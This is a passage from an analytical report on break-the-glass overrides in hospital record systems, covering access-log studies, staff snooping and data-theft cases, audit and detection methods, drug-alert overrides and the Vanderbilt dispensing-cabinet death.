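Access logs can show whether Povey was right to assume that users will seldom need questionable actions. In Norway these logs cover both self-activated and emergency access. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* and concluded that staff used its exception mechanisms too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

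According to Røstad's later thesis, as cited by Hystad, staff at eight hospitals in Central Norway used self-activated access 54,096 times and emergency access 67 times in one month. Hystad gives these as 17% and 0.07% of all record lookups. The percentages cannot both refer to the same total, because the first count is about 800 times the second, while 17% is only about 240 times 0.07%. The counts are therefore safer to rely on. The 17% is still plausible, since a separate project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo found that staff used self-activation to open about 15% of all the documents they viewed.

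Hystad's own data, from Sørlandet, show the reason for each of the 33,577 overrides in August and September 2013:

| Reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Document requests from public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
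| Seven other reasons for self-activation | 4,323 | 13% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |

Most of these overrides appear to be for office work, and the breakdown by job title supports this. The trust's 588 secretaries averaged 19.9 overrides each over the two months, roughly one every other working day, while its 452 senior doctors averaged 7.6. By these averages, secretaries made more than a third of all overrides. Nurses, by far the largest group of users, are not among the twelve job titles with the highest averages. The data cover only one trust, less than a year after it switched to decision-based access, and do not include the total number of lookups, so the share that were overrides can't be calculated.

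The Porto study shows more about the effect of the warning, because its logs cover the periods before and after the hospital introduced it. Between November 2007 and April 2009, when there was no barrier, staff outside the authorised group opened genetic reports 842 times, which was 84% of all accesses to these reports. From May 2009 to the end of 2012, after the override came into use, they tried to open them 5,608 times. They continued past the warning 3,071 times (55%) and stopped 2,537 times (45%).

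This works out at about 47 accesses a month from outside the group before the change and 70 a month after it. But the number of genetic reports almost tripled over the same period, from 2,875 to 7,774, so outside access fell relative to the number of reports. Ferreira and colleagues had no comparison group, and other things at the hospital may have changed over the five years. Still, the warning seems to have some effect, since almost half of the people who see it turn back.

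We don't know whether it turned back the right people. Some may have been curious about a colleague, and some may have been doctors who needed the result and were put off by the mention of consequences. Only 7% of those who gave up pressed the button to say they didn't want to see the report, and the rest closed the browser. Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether these users thought closing the window would keep the attempt out of the log. Some evidence from Norway suggests that logging also deters legitimate reading. In the survey by Andresen and Aasland, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the log would show it. Clinical users at Sørlandet told Hystad that giving themselves access felt like doing something illegal, even though it was a normal part of the job.

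These logs are all more than ten years old, and hospitals have replaced many of the systems since, but the difficulty seems to remain. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021) that self-authorised access produces so much data that it is hard to determine by hand which accesses were legitimate. They tested their solution on simulated logs, so their study provides no new count of how often staff use overrides.

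### When the exception becomes routine

Hospitals often use only the override logs to choose which accesses to check. This is a reasonable way to narrow the search, since staff at Rikshospitalet made more than a million lookups in October 2010 alone, but it works only if overrides are rare. Sørlandet had almost 17,000 a month. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the trust would need about nine full-time reviewers. Røstad and Edsberg also judged it infeasible to audit their log for misuse, partly because of its size and partly because so many of the reasons were uninformative.

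Emergency access would take much less time to review. By the same calculation, Sørlandet's 180 uses in two months would take a reviewer about one working day a month. A separate override for emergencies, like the one in DIPS, may therefore help, because its log stays short enough for someone to read. But a curious employee would have little reason to use it, since self-activation opens most of the same information and is logged among thousands of other entries.

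Staff also give worse reasons when overrides become routine. In the Rikshospitalet project that Hystad cites, a third of the people who gave themselves access most often did not consciously choose a reason from the list. The 17 frequent users interviewed were split about evenly between those who found the step irritating and those who said one gets used to it. Similarly, in Porto, one of the three heaviest users selected "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" for all 131 of their overrides, and another typed "I asked the patient's exam" 124 times. Ferreira and colleagues were unsure whether anyone at the hospital was following up on the reasons.

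Yet these repetitive entries can be useful to whoever writes the access rules. If the first of these users should belong to the group, the hospital could check once and add the name to the list, which would end the need for these overrides. If not, the user has made 131 false statements, which would be a good reason to talk to them. Røstad and Edsberg similarly found that the informative reasons in their log gave them a starting point for working out what access staff needed without an exception, and they thought that more structured and detailed logs would make this method very useful.

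Røstad then recommended six new standard reasons, based on what staff had been writing. They included referrals, requests from patients or relatives, and the release of information to insurers. According to Hystad, DIPS, a different product, now offers equivalents of four of the six. These make the log easier to sort, but the user still has to override. A fifth, visits to an outpatient clinic, is one of the standard links in DIPS that open a record automatically, so no override is needed.

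A hospital cannot always grant the missing access right. In Porto, about half of the reasons that users typed in themselves were that they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. It is hard to see why doctors should have to break the glass to read the results of tests they ordered. But the restriction came from a law on genetic information, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the law may not match how care works. The hospital could at most ask its ethics committee and board to review the list of authorised staff they had drawn up.

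A hospital that can grant the right has to decide how broad to make it. Sørlandet could give everyone who does quality checks ordinary access to any record. That would remove about 10,000 overrides from two months of logs and give reviewers more time for the rest, but staff would still read just as many records, and the log would no longer include their reasons. A narrower right would cover only the records on a checker's current worklist, but someone would have to keep the worklist up to date.

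## How have staff misused their access, and does later review catch it?

A single hospital trust can log thousands of overrides a month, so a few improper ones are easy to miss. But the best-documented abuse involved the routine access that staff have for their jobs. Some have looked up colleagues, relatives and celebrities, and others have sold patients' details. Audit logs often contain evidence of the misuse, but hospitals have tended to search them only after a patient complained.

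### Curiosity and money

Most staff who open a record improperly seem to do so out of curiosity, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota Health Records Access Study* (2013), a report to the state legislature. It cites a survey of 70 US health care providers by Veriphyr, a company whose software detects improper access. The most common breach in that survey was snooping on fellow employees (35%), followed by friends and relatives (27%). Veriphyr profits from concern about such breaches, but the ranking is plausible, since people tend to be most curious about people they know.

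In an invented example from the Minnesota study, a woman in a small community goes to her first pregnancy appointment and sees a neighbour from her church working at reception. She and her husband have told nobody about the pregnancy because they lost an earlier baby. Later that week, another member of the church congratulates her. She can't prove that the neighbour was the source, and the clinic would have little reason to check unless she complained.

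Staff also open the records of well-known patients they don't know personally. Hospital employees improperly opened Britney Spears's medical record in 2008 (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011, *Explanation-Based Auditing*). Cases like this may look more common than they are, because newspapers report them and hospitals watch the records of famous patients more closely. Oslo University Hospital told Riksrevisjonen, Norway's auditor general, that it reviewed the logs of high-profile patients every six months. Otherwise, it mainly reviewed the logs of patients who suspected improper access.

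Other figures suggest that money is the main motive. Yeng and colleagues cite a report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that insiders caused more than half of health care data breaches and that about 83% of those responsible wanted financial gain. The two surveys probably cover different kinds of misuse. Statistics on data breaches probably include people who steal thousands of records but may never include a nurse who reads a cousin's test results.

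### The sale of accident victims' details in Florida

CMS's *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a booklet from the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, describes one such theft in unusual detail. An employee who registered emergency patients for a hospital company with 22 locations in Florida had access through the job to records across central Florida. In 2009 the employee met a hospital volunteer who managed two chiropractic clinics. The manager paid the employee for the contact details of patients who had been in car accidents, and people working for the manager then phoned the patients to offer chiropractic treatment and legal services.

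In July 2011, the hospital missed a chance to stop the scheme. It fired the employee for looking up the records of a doctor who had been shot dead in one of the hospital's parking garages, but it did not check which other records the employee had opened. The manager then recruited the employee's wife, who also worked there.

A month later, a nurse at the hospital complained about a phone call. The caller had asked for her daughter, recited the details of the daughter's recent traffic accident and offered to provide a lawyer. This time the hospital searched the log for everyone who had opened the daughter's record. It found that the wife and another employee had opened it improperly, and it fired them both.

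The hospital then searched more widely and found that, between late 2009 and July 2011, someone using the first employee's login had viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients. Other staff in the same job normally opened 12,100 records over that period. Many of the patients had gone to emergency rooms where the employee did not work. The employee had paged through lists of ten patients at a time, spending less than a second on most screens and longer on those that showed a car accident. The speed was a strong sign of misuse by a person, but it would be a weak sign of misuse by an AI agent, which can read that fast during legitimate work.

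The log could not prove who had used the computer, because staff shared passwords and the system let one user log in at several computers at once. The hospital therefore compared the log with payroll records, which showed that the employee was at work when the improper access happened. An FBI agent added bank and telephone records. The employee admitted illegally obtaining the records of more than 12,000 patients and went to prison for a year and a day. The clinic manager got four years in prison, and the wife got two years' probation.

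According to CMS, the scheme went on for three years because the hospital failed to monitor its employees' access, although the dates in the booklet span about two. A simple monthly count of the records each registration clerk opened would probably have exposed the employee early. Checking overrides would probably not have helped, because the employee's ordinary access already covered most of what the manager wanted to buy.

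### Misuse of emergency access

There is less evidence about the misuse of overrides. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) write in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* that it happens more often than people generally assume, but they call the evidence anecdotal.

The most useful official figures come from Australia. My Health Record, the national system, holds online summaries of patients' health information, and patients can restrict who sees theirs. Health care providers can override these restrictions with an emergency access function, which the law reserves for serious threats to someone's life, health or safety, or to the public. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) reports that providers used the function 205 times in March 2019, up from 80 in July 2018. That was about 0.1% of all accesses to the system.

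Only 8.2% of those 205 uses involved a record that the patient had restricted. The other 188 or so involved records with no restriction to override. The auditors concluded that providers needed more training. A lack of training seems a better explanation than snooping, because a curious employee would gain nothing by declaring an emergency to open an unrestricted record and would draw attention by doing so.

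The auditors were more critical of the follow-up. The Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, asked the provider for a written explanation each time someone used the function, but some providers never replied, and the agency had no written procedure for assessing the replies it did get. The Audit Office concluded the agency could not be confident that every use was lawful. The agency agreed to review its monitoring, and its *Implementation scope of ANAO recommendations* (2020) covers that work.

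Use of the function kept growing, reaching 6,557 times in 2022, or about 546 a month. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, then surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies, all of which had used it that year. *Handling of personal information* (OAIC, 2024) reports that 222 of them answered a question about how often they had used emergency access, and 65% of those said they had not used it at all, which suggests that many did not know their staff had used it. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs, although the regulator recommends doing so regularly.

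Sixteen respondents had found potential or actual misuse. The law requires them to report it to both the agency and the regulator, but only six said they had told the agency and five the regulator. A few practices and pharmacies said they had used emergency access for purposes the law does not authorise, such as checking their own staff's health information. Sixteen is probably an undercount, since an organisation that does not know it used the function is unlikely to have looked for misuse. The survey also leaves out public hospitals, because the regulator could not assess them under the provision it used.

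The evidence of misuse is much better for ordinary access, where investigators have established who did what and courts have convicted people. The evidence on overrides mostly shows confusion and poor supervision. Few organisations have checked whether staff misuse overrides, so this evidence doesn't show that such misuse is rare.

### What an audit log records

HIPAA requires hospitals to record and examine activity (section 164.312(b)) and to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports (section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)). The rules do not specify what each log entry must contain.

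Specification E2147, from the standards organisation ASTM, is more detailed. Each log entry should identify the user, the date and time, the user's location and the patient information involved. The log should cover viewing as well as creation, change and deletion, and a change must not hide what the record contained before. Hospitals should keep the log for as long as they keep the medical record, and for at least ten years for adult patients.

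Real logs can be simpler. Fabbri and LeFevre studied one from the University of Michigan Health System that had four main fields: time, user, patient and a code for the action, such as viewing laboratory reports. The logs at the four Norwegian trusts that Riksrevisjonen examined also recorded the type of access and, for self-activated and emergency access, the stated reason.

For most accesses, a reviewer can see who opened what and when, but not why. For overrides, the reason staff enter is supposed to fill that gap. But Riksrevisjonen found that the record systems at all four trusts accepted any word or character as a reason, even a full stop. Staff also said, as at Sørlandet, that the standard reasons did not fit their work well. Riksrevisjonen concluded that the trusts had a poor basis for checking whether staff had needed the access.

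Staff could see some patient information without giving a reason. When one employee at the University Hospital of North Norway self-activated access to a patient, other staff could also open the record for 24 hours, as ordinary access. At the hospitals that used DIPS, staff could see a list of every admission, outpatient visit and referral without opening the record. A curious colleague could therefore learn, without using an override, that someone had been to a psychiatric clinic.

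### How reviewers search the log

In Minnesota, patient complaints were the most common reason for checking for improper access, and 87% of the 212 hospitals and clinics that answered the state's survey did so in response to complaints. Fewer hospitals (34%) than clinics (57%) acted on alerts from their record system. Of all respondents, 57% said their system's inability to flag suspicious access was a problem.

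Many facilities also checked random samples of employees or records, but their comments to the Minnesota Department of Health indicated that this was an inefficient way to find misuse. If one access in 200 is improper, a reviewer who checks 100 accesses at random will find an average of 0.5 improper ones.

Reviewers can catch more misuse by looking for likely motives. Some Minnesota facilities compared employees' surnames and addresses with those of patients to find relatives. Others looked for employees who opened unusually many records, or set up news alerts for local accidents and crimes whose victims might have come to their hospital. News alerts might have caught the Florida employee who looked up the murdered doctor, and counting the records each employee opened would almost certainly have caught the sale of patient details.

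Software can automate these comparisons. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes a program that combines personnel data with the log and flags access to the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbours and well-known patients. The privacy office must follow up every alert, with the employee's supervisor if necessary, and closes the case if the access had a work-related purpose. The program would presumably raise many alerts about a small-town nurse who treats neighbours every week, but it might miss an employee who looks up a former partner with a different surname and address.

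### Clearing the accesses that the record explains

Fabbri and LeFevre's program instead searches for an innocent explanation for each access, so that reviewers can concentrate on the accesses it can't explain. It relies on the traces that legitimate work usually leaves elsewhere in the hospital's database. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record.

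The program treats an explanation as a path through the database from the patient to the user who opened the record. For Alice, the path goes through the appointments table. Other paths are longer. Suppose Bob had an appointment with Dr. Mike, and Dr. Dave opened Bob's record. If the staff table shows that both doctors work in paediatrics, the path runs from Bob to Mike to the department to Dave. An appointment between Alice and another doctor would not by itself explain Dave's access, because nothing connects that doctor to Dave.

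Each type of path is a template that the program can apply to the whole log. The program also suggests new templates by searching for paths that explain many accesses, and an administrator reviews each one before the hospital uses it. Hospital databases often don't record who works with whom, so the program infers some groups of coworkers.

These are much like the links that DIPS uses to grant ordinary access, but a later check can also find links that were registered late. If a patient changes wards at night and nobody registers the transfer until morning, the link comes too late to give the new ward access, but a reviewer will find it in the database the next day.

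In a test on more than 4.5 million accesses at the University of Michigan Health System, the program found explanations for over 94%. But the health system collected more than 4 million log entries in one week. If 6% of those remained unexplained and each took five minutes to review, the health system would need about 500 full-time reviewers. The method therefore works best as a first filter, with other checks to choose among the remaining accesses.

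An explained access can still be improper. The paediatrics template would clear a doctor who looked up a colleague's patient out of curiosity. Another template clears an access if the same user has opened the same record before, so if an employee snoops once without being caught, it would clear later snooping in that record.

Stark and colleagues also sort accesses into two groups, plausible and questionable. They applied their method to more than 60,000 transactions at a large university medical centre. The method needs little data, and nobody has to label past accesses as proper or improper first. People inside the hospital and outside experts checked the results by hand. The hospital's data protection officer can now concentrate on the questionable accesses instead of checking random samples.

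This is a practical gain, but it is hard to say how much misuse the method finds. Experts can judge whether a questionable access looks suspicious. To know how many improper accesses the method passed as plausible, they would need a complete list of the improper ones, which no hospital has for its real log.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if misuse is rare. Suppose 0.5% of a hospital's 10,000 overrides are improper, and its detector flags 90% of the improper ones and 5% of the proper ones. It would flag 45 improper overrides and about 500 proper ones.

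| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Proper | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 alerts, about 8%, are real. If *p* is the share of overrides that are improper, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of proper overrides that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

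Because *p* is so small, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few improper overrides. A detector that caught all 50 improper overrides at the same false alarm rate would raise the share of alerts that are real only to about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise that share to about 47%.

The original detector would still be worth having. At five minutes each, the 543 alerts would take one reviewer a little over a week, and a random sample of the same size would contain only about three improper overrides. But for every real offence, the hospital would question innocent staff 11 times, perhaps the same few people repeatedly. Reviewers might also get used to innocent explanations and start accepting bad ones.

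The figures in this example are assumptions. The true share of improper overrides is unknown, which also makes published test results hard to interpret. Yeng and colleagues report precision (the share of alerts that flag actual misuse) between 0.655 and 0.998 for their best-performing detectors, depending on the approach. However, the amount of misuse in their simulated logs depends on how they set up the simulation. If misuse is rarer in a real hospital, the same detector will have lower precision there.

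### How often the Norwegian trusts looked

None of the four Norwegian trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, so better detectors would have made little difference there. St. Olavs Hospital estimated that it made about ten checks a year, and the University Hospital of North Norway made 45 in three years. Oslo University Hospital alone had more than 100 million lookups a year.

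Helse Bergen reported reviewing its emergency access log every month, though its other checks were sporadic. This fits the idea that a hospital is more likely to read a short log. Of the 16 departments the auditor tested across the four trusts, only one checked on its own initiative whether staff followed the rules, and most did not know how to get the logs.

All four trusts said their methods were unsuited to detecting snooping. St. Olavs said it had discovered cases only through specific suspicions and tips from patients. Riksrevisjonen concluded that it would be almost a matter of chance whether the trusts discovered snooping.

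Between 2011 and 2013, Helse Bergen registered 159 breaches of its rules on electronic records, while St. Olavs registered five. Staff in Bergen are unlikely to have behaved thirty times worse, and both trusts acknowledged that staff reported too few incidents, so the counts probably don't show how often misuse occurred. The University Hospital of North Norway registered 22 incidents in its electronic system, which led to two dismissals and nine written warnings. The other three trusts had no overview of what had happened to the staff involved.

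The health minister promised to require the regional health authorities to follow up the findings from January 2015. The trusts also pointed to a joint project on a statistical method for spotting unusual patterns in the logs, whose final report was due that March. The problem seems to have persisted, since Yeng and colleagues at a Norwegian university were still trying to solve it in 2021.

### Warning staff by email

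A quick response to an improper access may prevent the next one. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested this at a large American academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, its monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The centre emailed a random 219 of them the same night to say that someone had noticed the access and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

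Four of the warned employees (2%) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 of the unwarned employees (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, and 313 of them involved the same patient as the first time. A program that cleared an access because the user had opened the record before would have cleared nearly all of these violations.

The difference is too large to be chance, but the trial has several weaknesses. It took place at a single centre, and it ended in July for everyone, so the researchers could follow an employee flagged in June for only a few weeks. They call the trial nonrandomised but describe random selection. Their description of the statistical test refers to hospitals' Medicaid costs and appears to come from a different study. One of the three researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient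 records.

The trial also measured only what the monitoring system could detect, so a warned employee who appeared to stop snooping might have asked a colleague to look instead. And the emails could not prevent the first offence, which may do the most harm if the employee learns something and passes it on. Still, an email costs almost nothing, and the result suggests that many staff stop when they learn that someone is watching.

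The researchers report that the centre later verified all the violations they counted, so the trial does not show how staff would react to false alerts. If a hospital sent such an email for every alert in the example above, about 11 out of 12 emails would go to staff who had done nothing wrong. Some of those staff might then hesitate to open a record they needed.

### Letting patients see who opened their record

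Since complaints have exposed so much misuse, hospitals might find more by showing patients the log. Patients in Norway have a legal right to a printout of who has opened their record, and ASTM's specification also says patients should be able to get this information. Few patients in Minnesota asked for their log. The state's study found that the logs were too long and poorly formatted to be useful to patients, and privacy officers said that investigating a complaint together with the patient often worked better than handing over a log.

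Names alone may also alarm patients needlessly. Fabbri and LeFevre point out that a patient probably knows their own doctor but not the nurse who admitted them or the radiologist who read their X-ray. A patient interviewed for *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* felt uncomfortable after noticing that a health worker other than their dietitian had opened old reports. The patient could not see why, though the access may have been proper.

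Fabbri and LeFevre therefore suggest showing a short explanation next to each entry, such as "Radiologist Ron reviewed Alice's x-rays for Dr. Dave." Patients could then report any suspicious access that had no explanation. This should reduce groundless complaints and direct attention to the accesses that the program could not explain. Their experiment tested whether a program could produce the explanations, but did not test whether patients would use them to find misuse.

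Some patients may have suspicions to report. In *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,157 users of national patient portals in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden who had recently received mental health care. Of these, 10.7% said that unauthorised people had seen their health information. The respondents were volunteers describing their own experiences, so the figure does not measure how often staff snoop. It may also include access by people outside the health service.

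None of these studies compared hospitals that show patients the log with hospitals that do not, so it is unclear how much misuse showing it would prevent or reveal. This check also depends on patients being well enough to read the log. The unconscious patient with the head wound could read it only after recovering, and would then see that a stranger had opened the psychiatric notes at 3:14 a.m. That entry could easily look like snooping if the doctor's reason were not shown next to it.

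## Who may place an order, and what happens when its safety checks are overridden?

When the doctor opens the psychiatric notes at 3:14 a.m., the main risk is to the patient's privacy. If the doctor then orders an antidote, that order could injure or kill the patient. Hospitals therefore control ordering more tightly than reading records. Only some staff may place orders, and software and pharmacists check many of them before a drug reaches the patient. But staff can override these controls too. Doctors dismiss most warnings about drug interactions, nurses can take some drugs from a cabinet before a pharmacist has seen the order, and pharmacists in most US states can refill some prescriptions without asking the prescriber.

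### Licence and privileges

In the United States, a state licence determines what members of a profession may do, including whether they may prescribe. A hospital then grants each doctor privileges, which specify what that doctor may do there. A skin specialist and a cancer specialist can hold the same licence, but the hospital might let only the cancer specialist order chemotherapy.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires hospital staff to follow the law and the orders of the practitioners responsible for the patient's care when giving drugs. Other practitioners may order drugs only if they comply with state law, hospital policies and the medical staff's bylaws. Authority to order drugs therefore depends on the person's profession, the hospital and usually the patient. A break-glass override doesn't change who has that authority, so a nurse who used one to read restricted notes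 would still have no authority to prescribe.

### Orders that someone else enters

The AMA's *Is order entry a physician-only EHR task?* explains that nurses, medical assistants and other staff may enter orders under a doctor's guidance if state rules allow it. They must not make the medical decision, which includes choosing the order, the linked diagnosis and the rationale. For example, a scribe sitting beside the doctor may enter any type of order as a draft for the doctor to sign.

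A co-signature gives the doctor less control than a draft does. A co-signed order usually takes effect when the staff member signs it, before the doctor adds a second signature, so the laboratory may already have done the test by the time the doctor notices an error.

Verbal orders are faster still, since a nurse or another authorised person acts on the doctor's spoken order at once. According to the AMA's *Are verbal orders prohibited?*, federal rules do not ban them, but regulators discourage them for drugs, and many hospitals set their own restrictions. The person who receives the order should repeat it back so the doctor can catch a misheard drug or dose. The doctor, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, must sign the order promptly afterwards. A federal 48-hour deadline for signing lapsed in 2012, though states may set their own.

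| Type of order | Who enters it | When staff can act on it | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | The doctor | Once the doctor signs | Signs at the time |
| Draft order | A scribe, nurse or assistant | Once the doctor signs | Reviews, then signs |
| Co-signed order | An authorised staff member | Usually once the staff member signs | Signs later |
| Verbal order | The person who hears it | At once | Speaks the order and signs later |
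| Standing order | Usually a nurse | As soon as the patient meets the listed conditions | Usually signs later |

### Standing orders

A standing order lets a nurse start treatment without a specific order from a doctor, provided the patient meets the hospital's written conditions. An emergency department might have standing orders for suspected heart attacks, strokes or severe asthma. Another standing order might let a nurse replace potassium when a blood test shows the patient's level is below a set value.

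Federal rules allow standing orders only under strict conditions. The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each standing order in advance, base it on recognised guidelines and review it regularly. The order must state the criteria for starting it, and it may not require nurses to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. A practitioner responsible for the patient must sign the order afterwards, except for flu and pneumococcal vaccines. The practitioner must also be able to cancel or change an order that the patient did not need. The rules prohibit standing orders for some uses, such as physically restraining a patient.

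In an emergency, a practitioner may sign for the use of a standing order after the patient is treated. CMS clarified in a letter to inspectors that the signature is required, but that the timing of the documentation should not interfere with an effective emergency response.

Medical practices may restrict which orders staff can place more tightly than hospitals do. The AMA describes a policy under which office staff can place standing orders for vaccines, screening and simple on-the-spot tests, but not for prescription drugs, expensive scans, referrals or procedures. The permitted orders require little judgement because the policy specifies the test and the diagnosis code.

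A standing order could let a nurse take the unconscious patient's blood for a clotting test as soon as the record showed a prescription for a blood thinner, without waiting for the doctor. A standing order would be much less suitable for giving the antidote, because the two medication lists name different blood thinners and someone has to decide which list to believe.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

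When a doctor orders a drug, the EHR may warn that it could interact with another drug, that the dose looks wrong or that the patient is allergic. Most of these warnings are soft stops, which the doctor can override by clicking through them or giving a reason, while a hard stop blocks the order.

Doctors override most soft stops about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an overall override rate of 79.8%, ranging from 55.4% to 95.7% in individual studies. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%.

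It is much less clear how many of these overrides are mistakes. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. This range suggests that the alerts, and perhaps the standards for judging overrides, differed greatly between studies. The reasons that doctors enter don't make clear which overrides are mistakes either. One of the most common, "Will monitor", could mean that the doctor has planned a blood test or only wanted to close the window.

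An older study by Karen Nanji and colleagues covered all types of alerts and about two million medication orders. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%, and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The rate depended heavily on the type of alert. Prescribers overrode 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the hospital's preferred list, where ignoring the alert may cost the hospital money, and 78% of warnings related to kidney function, where it could harm the patient.

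Clinicians probably override some alerts because of information the software doesn't use. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning for patients whose genes affect how they break down common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% otherwise. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again. That is sensible if the earlier course was similar, but less so if the patient took two tablets last year and now needs them daily.

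A high override rate would matter most if the alerts prevented a lot of harm. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled the eight best studies they could find, covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise, so it does not rule out a benefit.

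*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more favourable. Almost all of the 69 studies it covers reported better prescribing, and most of those that looked at patient outcomes reported a benefit there too. But the paper also covers warnings about doses and laboratory results, which may be more useful than interaction warnings because they depend more on the individual patient.

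### A trial of a nearly hard stop

If doctors ignore soft stops, a hospital could make the alert harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2010, at two Philadelphia hospitals. They chose the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Strom calls this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter" in an account by Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial.

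The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the intervention group, clinicians saw a pop-up stating that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade-press report, they could override it by entering the one accepted reason, preventing a particular type of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist and bypassing the computer. For the control group, the hospital kept its usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber about the interaction.

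| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with a known treatment delay | 4 | 0 |

The stop worked about four times as well as the phone call, but two patients got the antibiotic late and two others got warfarin late. The trial began in August 2006 and was due to last seven months, but the hospital's ethics board ended it after six because of the delays. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm. The same board had first objected to the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously better that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

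Strom and colleagues counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, whether or not the patient needed it. A doctor who gave up on a necessary prescription was therefore counted as a success, and the four delays may well be among the 111 successes. Some patients do need both drugs. About 300 a year received the combination at the two hospitals, including some people with HIV.

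Four delays among 111 abandoned orders might be acceptable if the other patients avoided serious bleeding, but the main result measured orders, not bleeding. The trial does show that a strict stop can cause harm when the list of exceptions is short and the other way to get past it is slow. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call.

### Drugs that a cabinet releases before a pharmacist's check

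Many wards keep drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked cupboard controlled by a computer. Normally, a doctor orders a drug and a pharmacist checks the order. The drug then appears on the patient's list at the cabinet, and the nurse takes it out. An override lets the nurse take out a drug that is not on the list before a pharmacist has reviewed an order. This saves time when a patient stops breathing and the team needs a drug within seconds. The hospital decides which drugs staff can get this way.

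Staff use cabinet overrides, like record overrides, even when nothing is urgent. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, lists several reasons, including confusion about which overrides the hospital permits, inadequate training and queues at the cabinet. A late prescription can also lead to an override, because a nurse who knows the order is coming may not want to wait for it.

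### The death at Vanderbilt

A death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows what the pharmacist's check can prevent. The federal inspection findings in CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) describe a 75-year-old patient who came in on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain and was improving. Two days later, the patient was due for a scan and asked for something to relieve claustrophobia. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and the pharmacy approved it two minutes later.

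A nurse who was helping across the unit while training a new colleague went to fetch the drug. The nurse told inspectors it was not on the patient's list, although the inspectors' timeline shows it there from 2:49. At 2:59 the nurse switched to the override, typed "VE" and took the first drug that came up. The cabinet searched by generic name, so that drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

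Several warnings failed to stop the mistake. A red box on the screen displayed a notice that overrides were for urgent orders. Unlike Versed, vecuronium comes as a powder that staff must mix with liquid, and the vial's cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". The nurse read the mixing instructions but did not check the name again.

The nurse injected the drug and left. Radiology staff could see the patient on camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show breathing. At 3:29 the hospital called its resuscitation team, and the patient died early the next morning. One doctor told inspectors the leading explanation was that the medication error had contributed to the collapse. A hospital quality adviser disputed this because the dose was so small. But the hospital could not establish the dose, because the nurse had not recorded it and nobody could tell which liquid was in which syringe.

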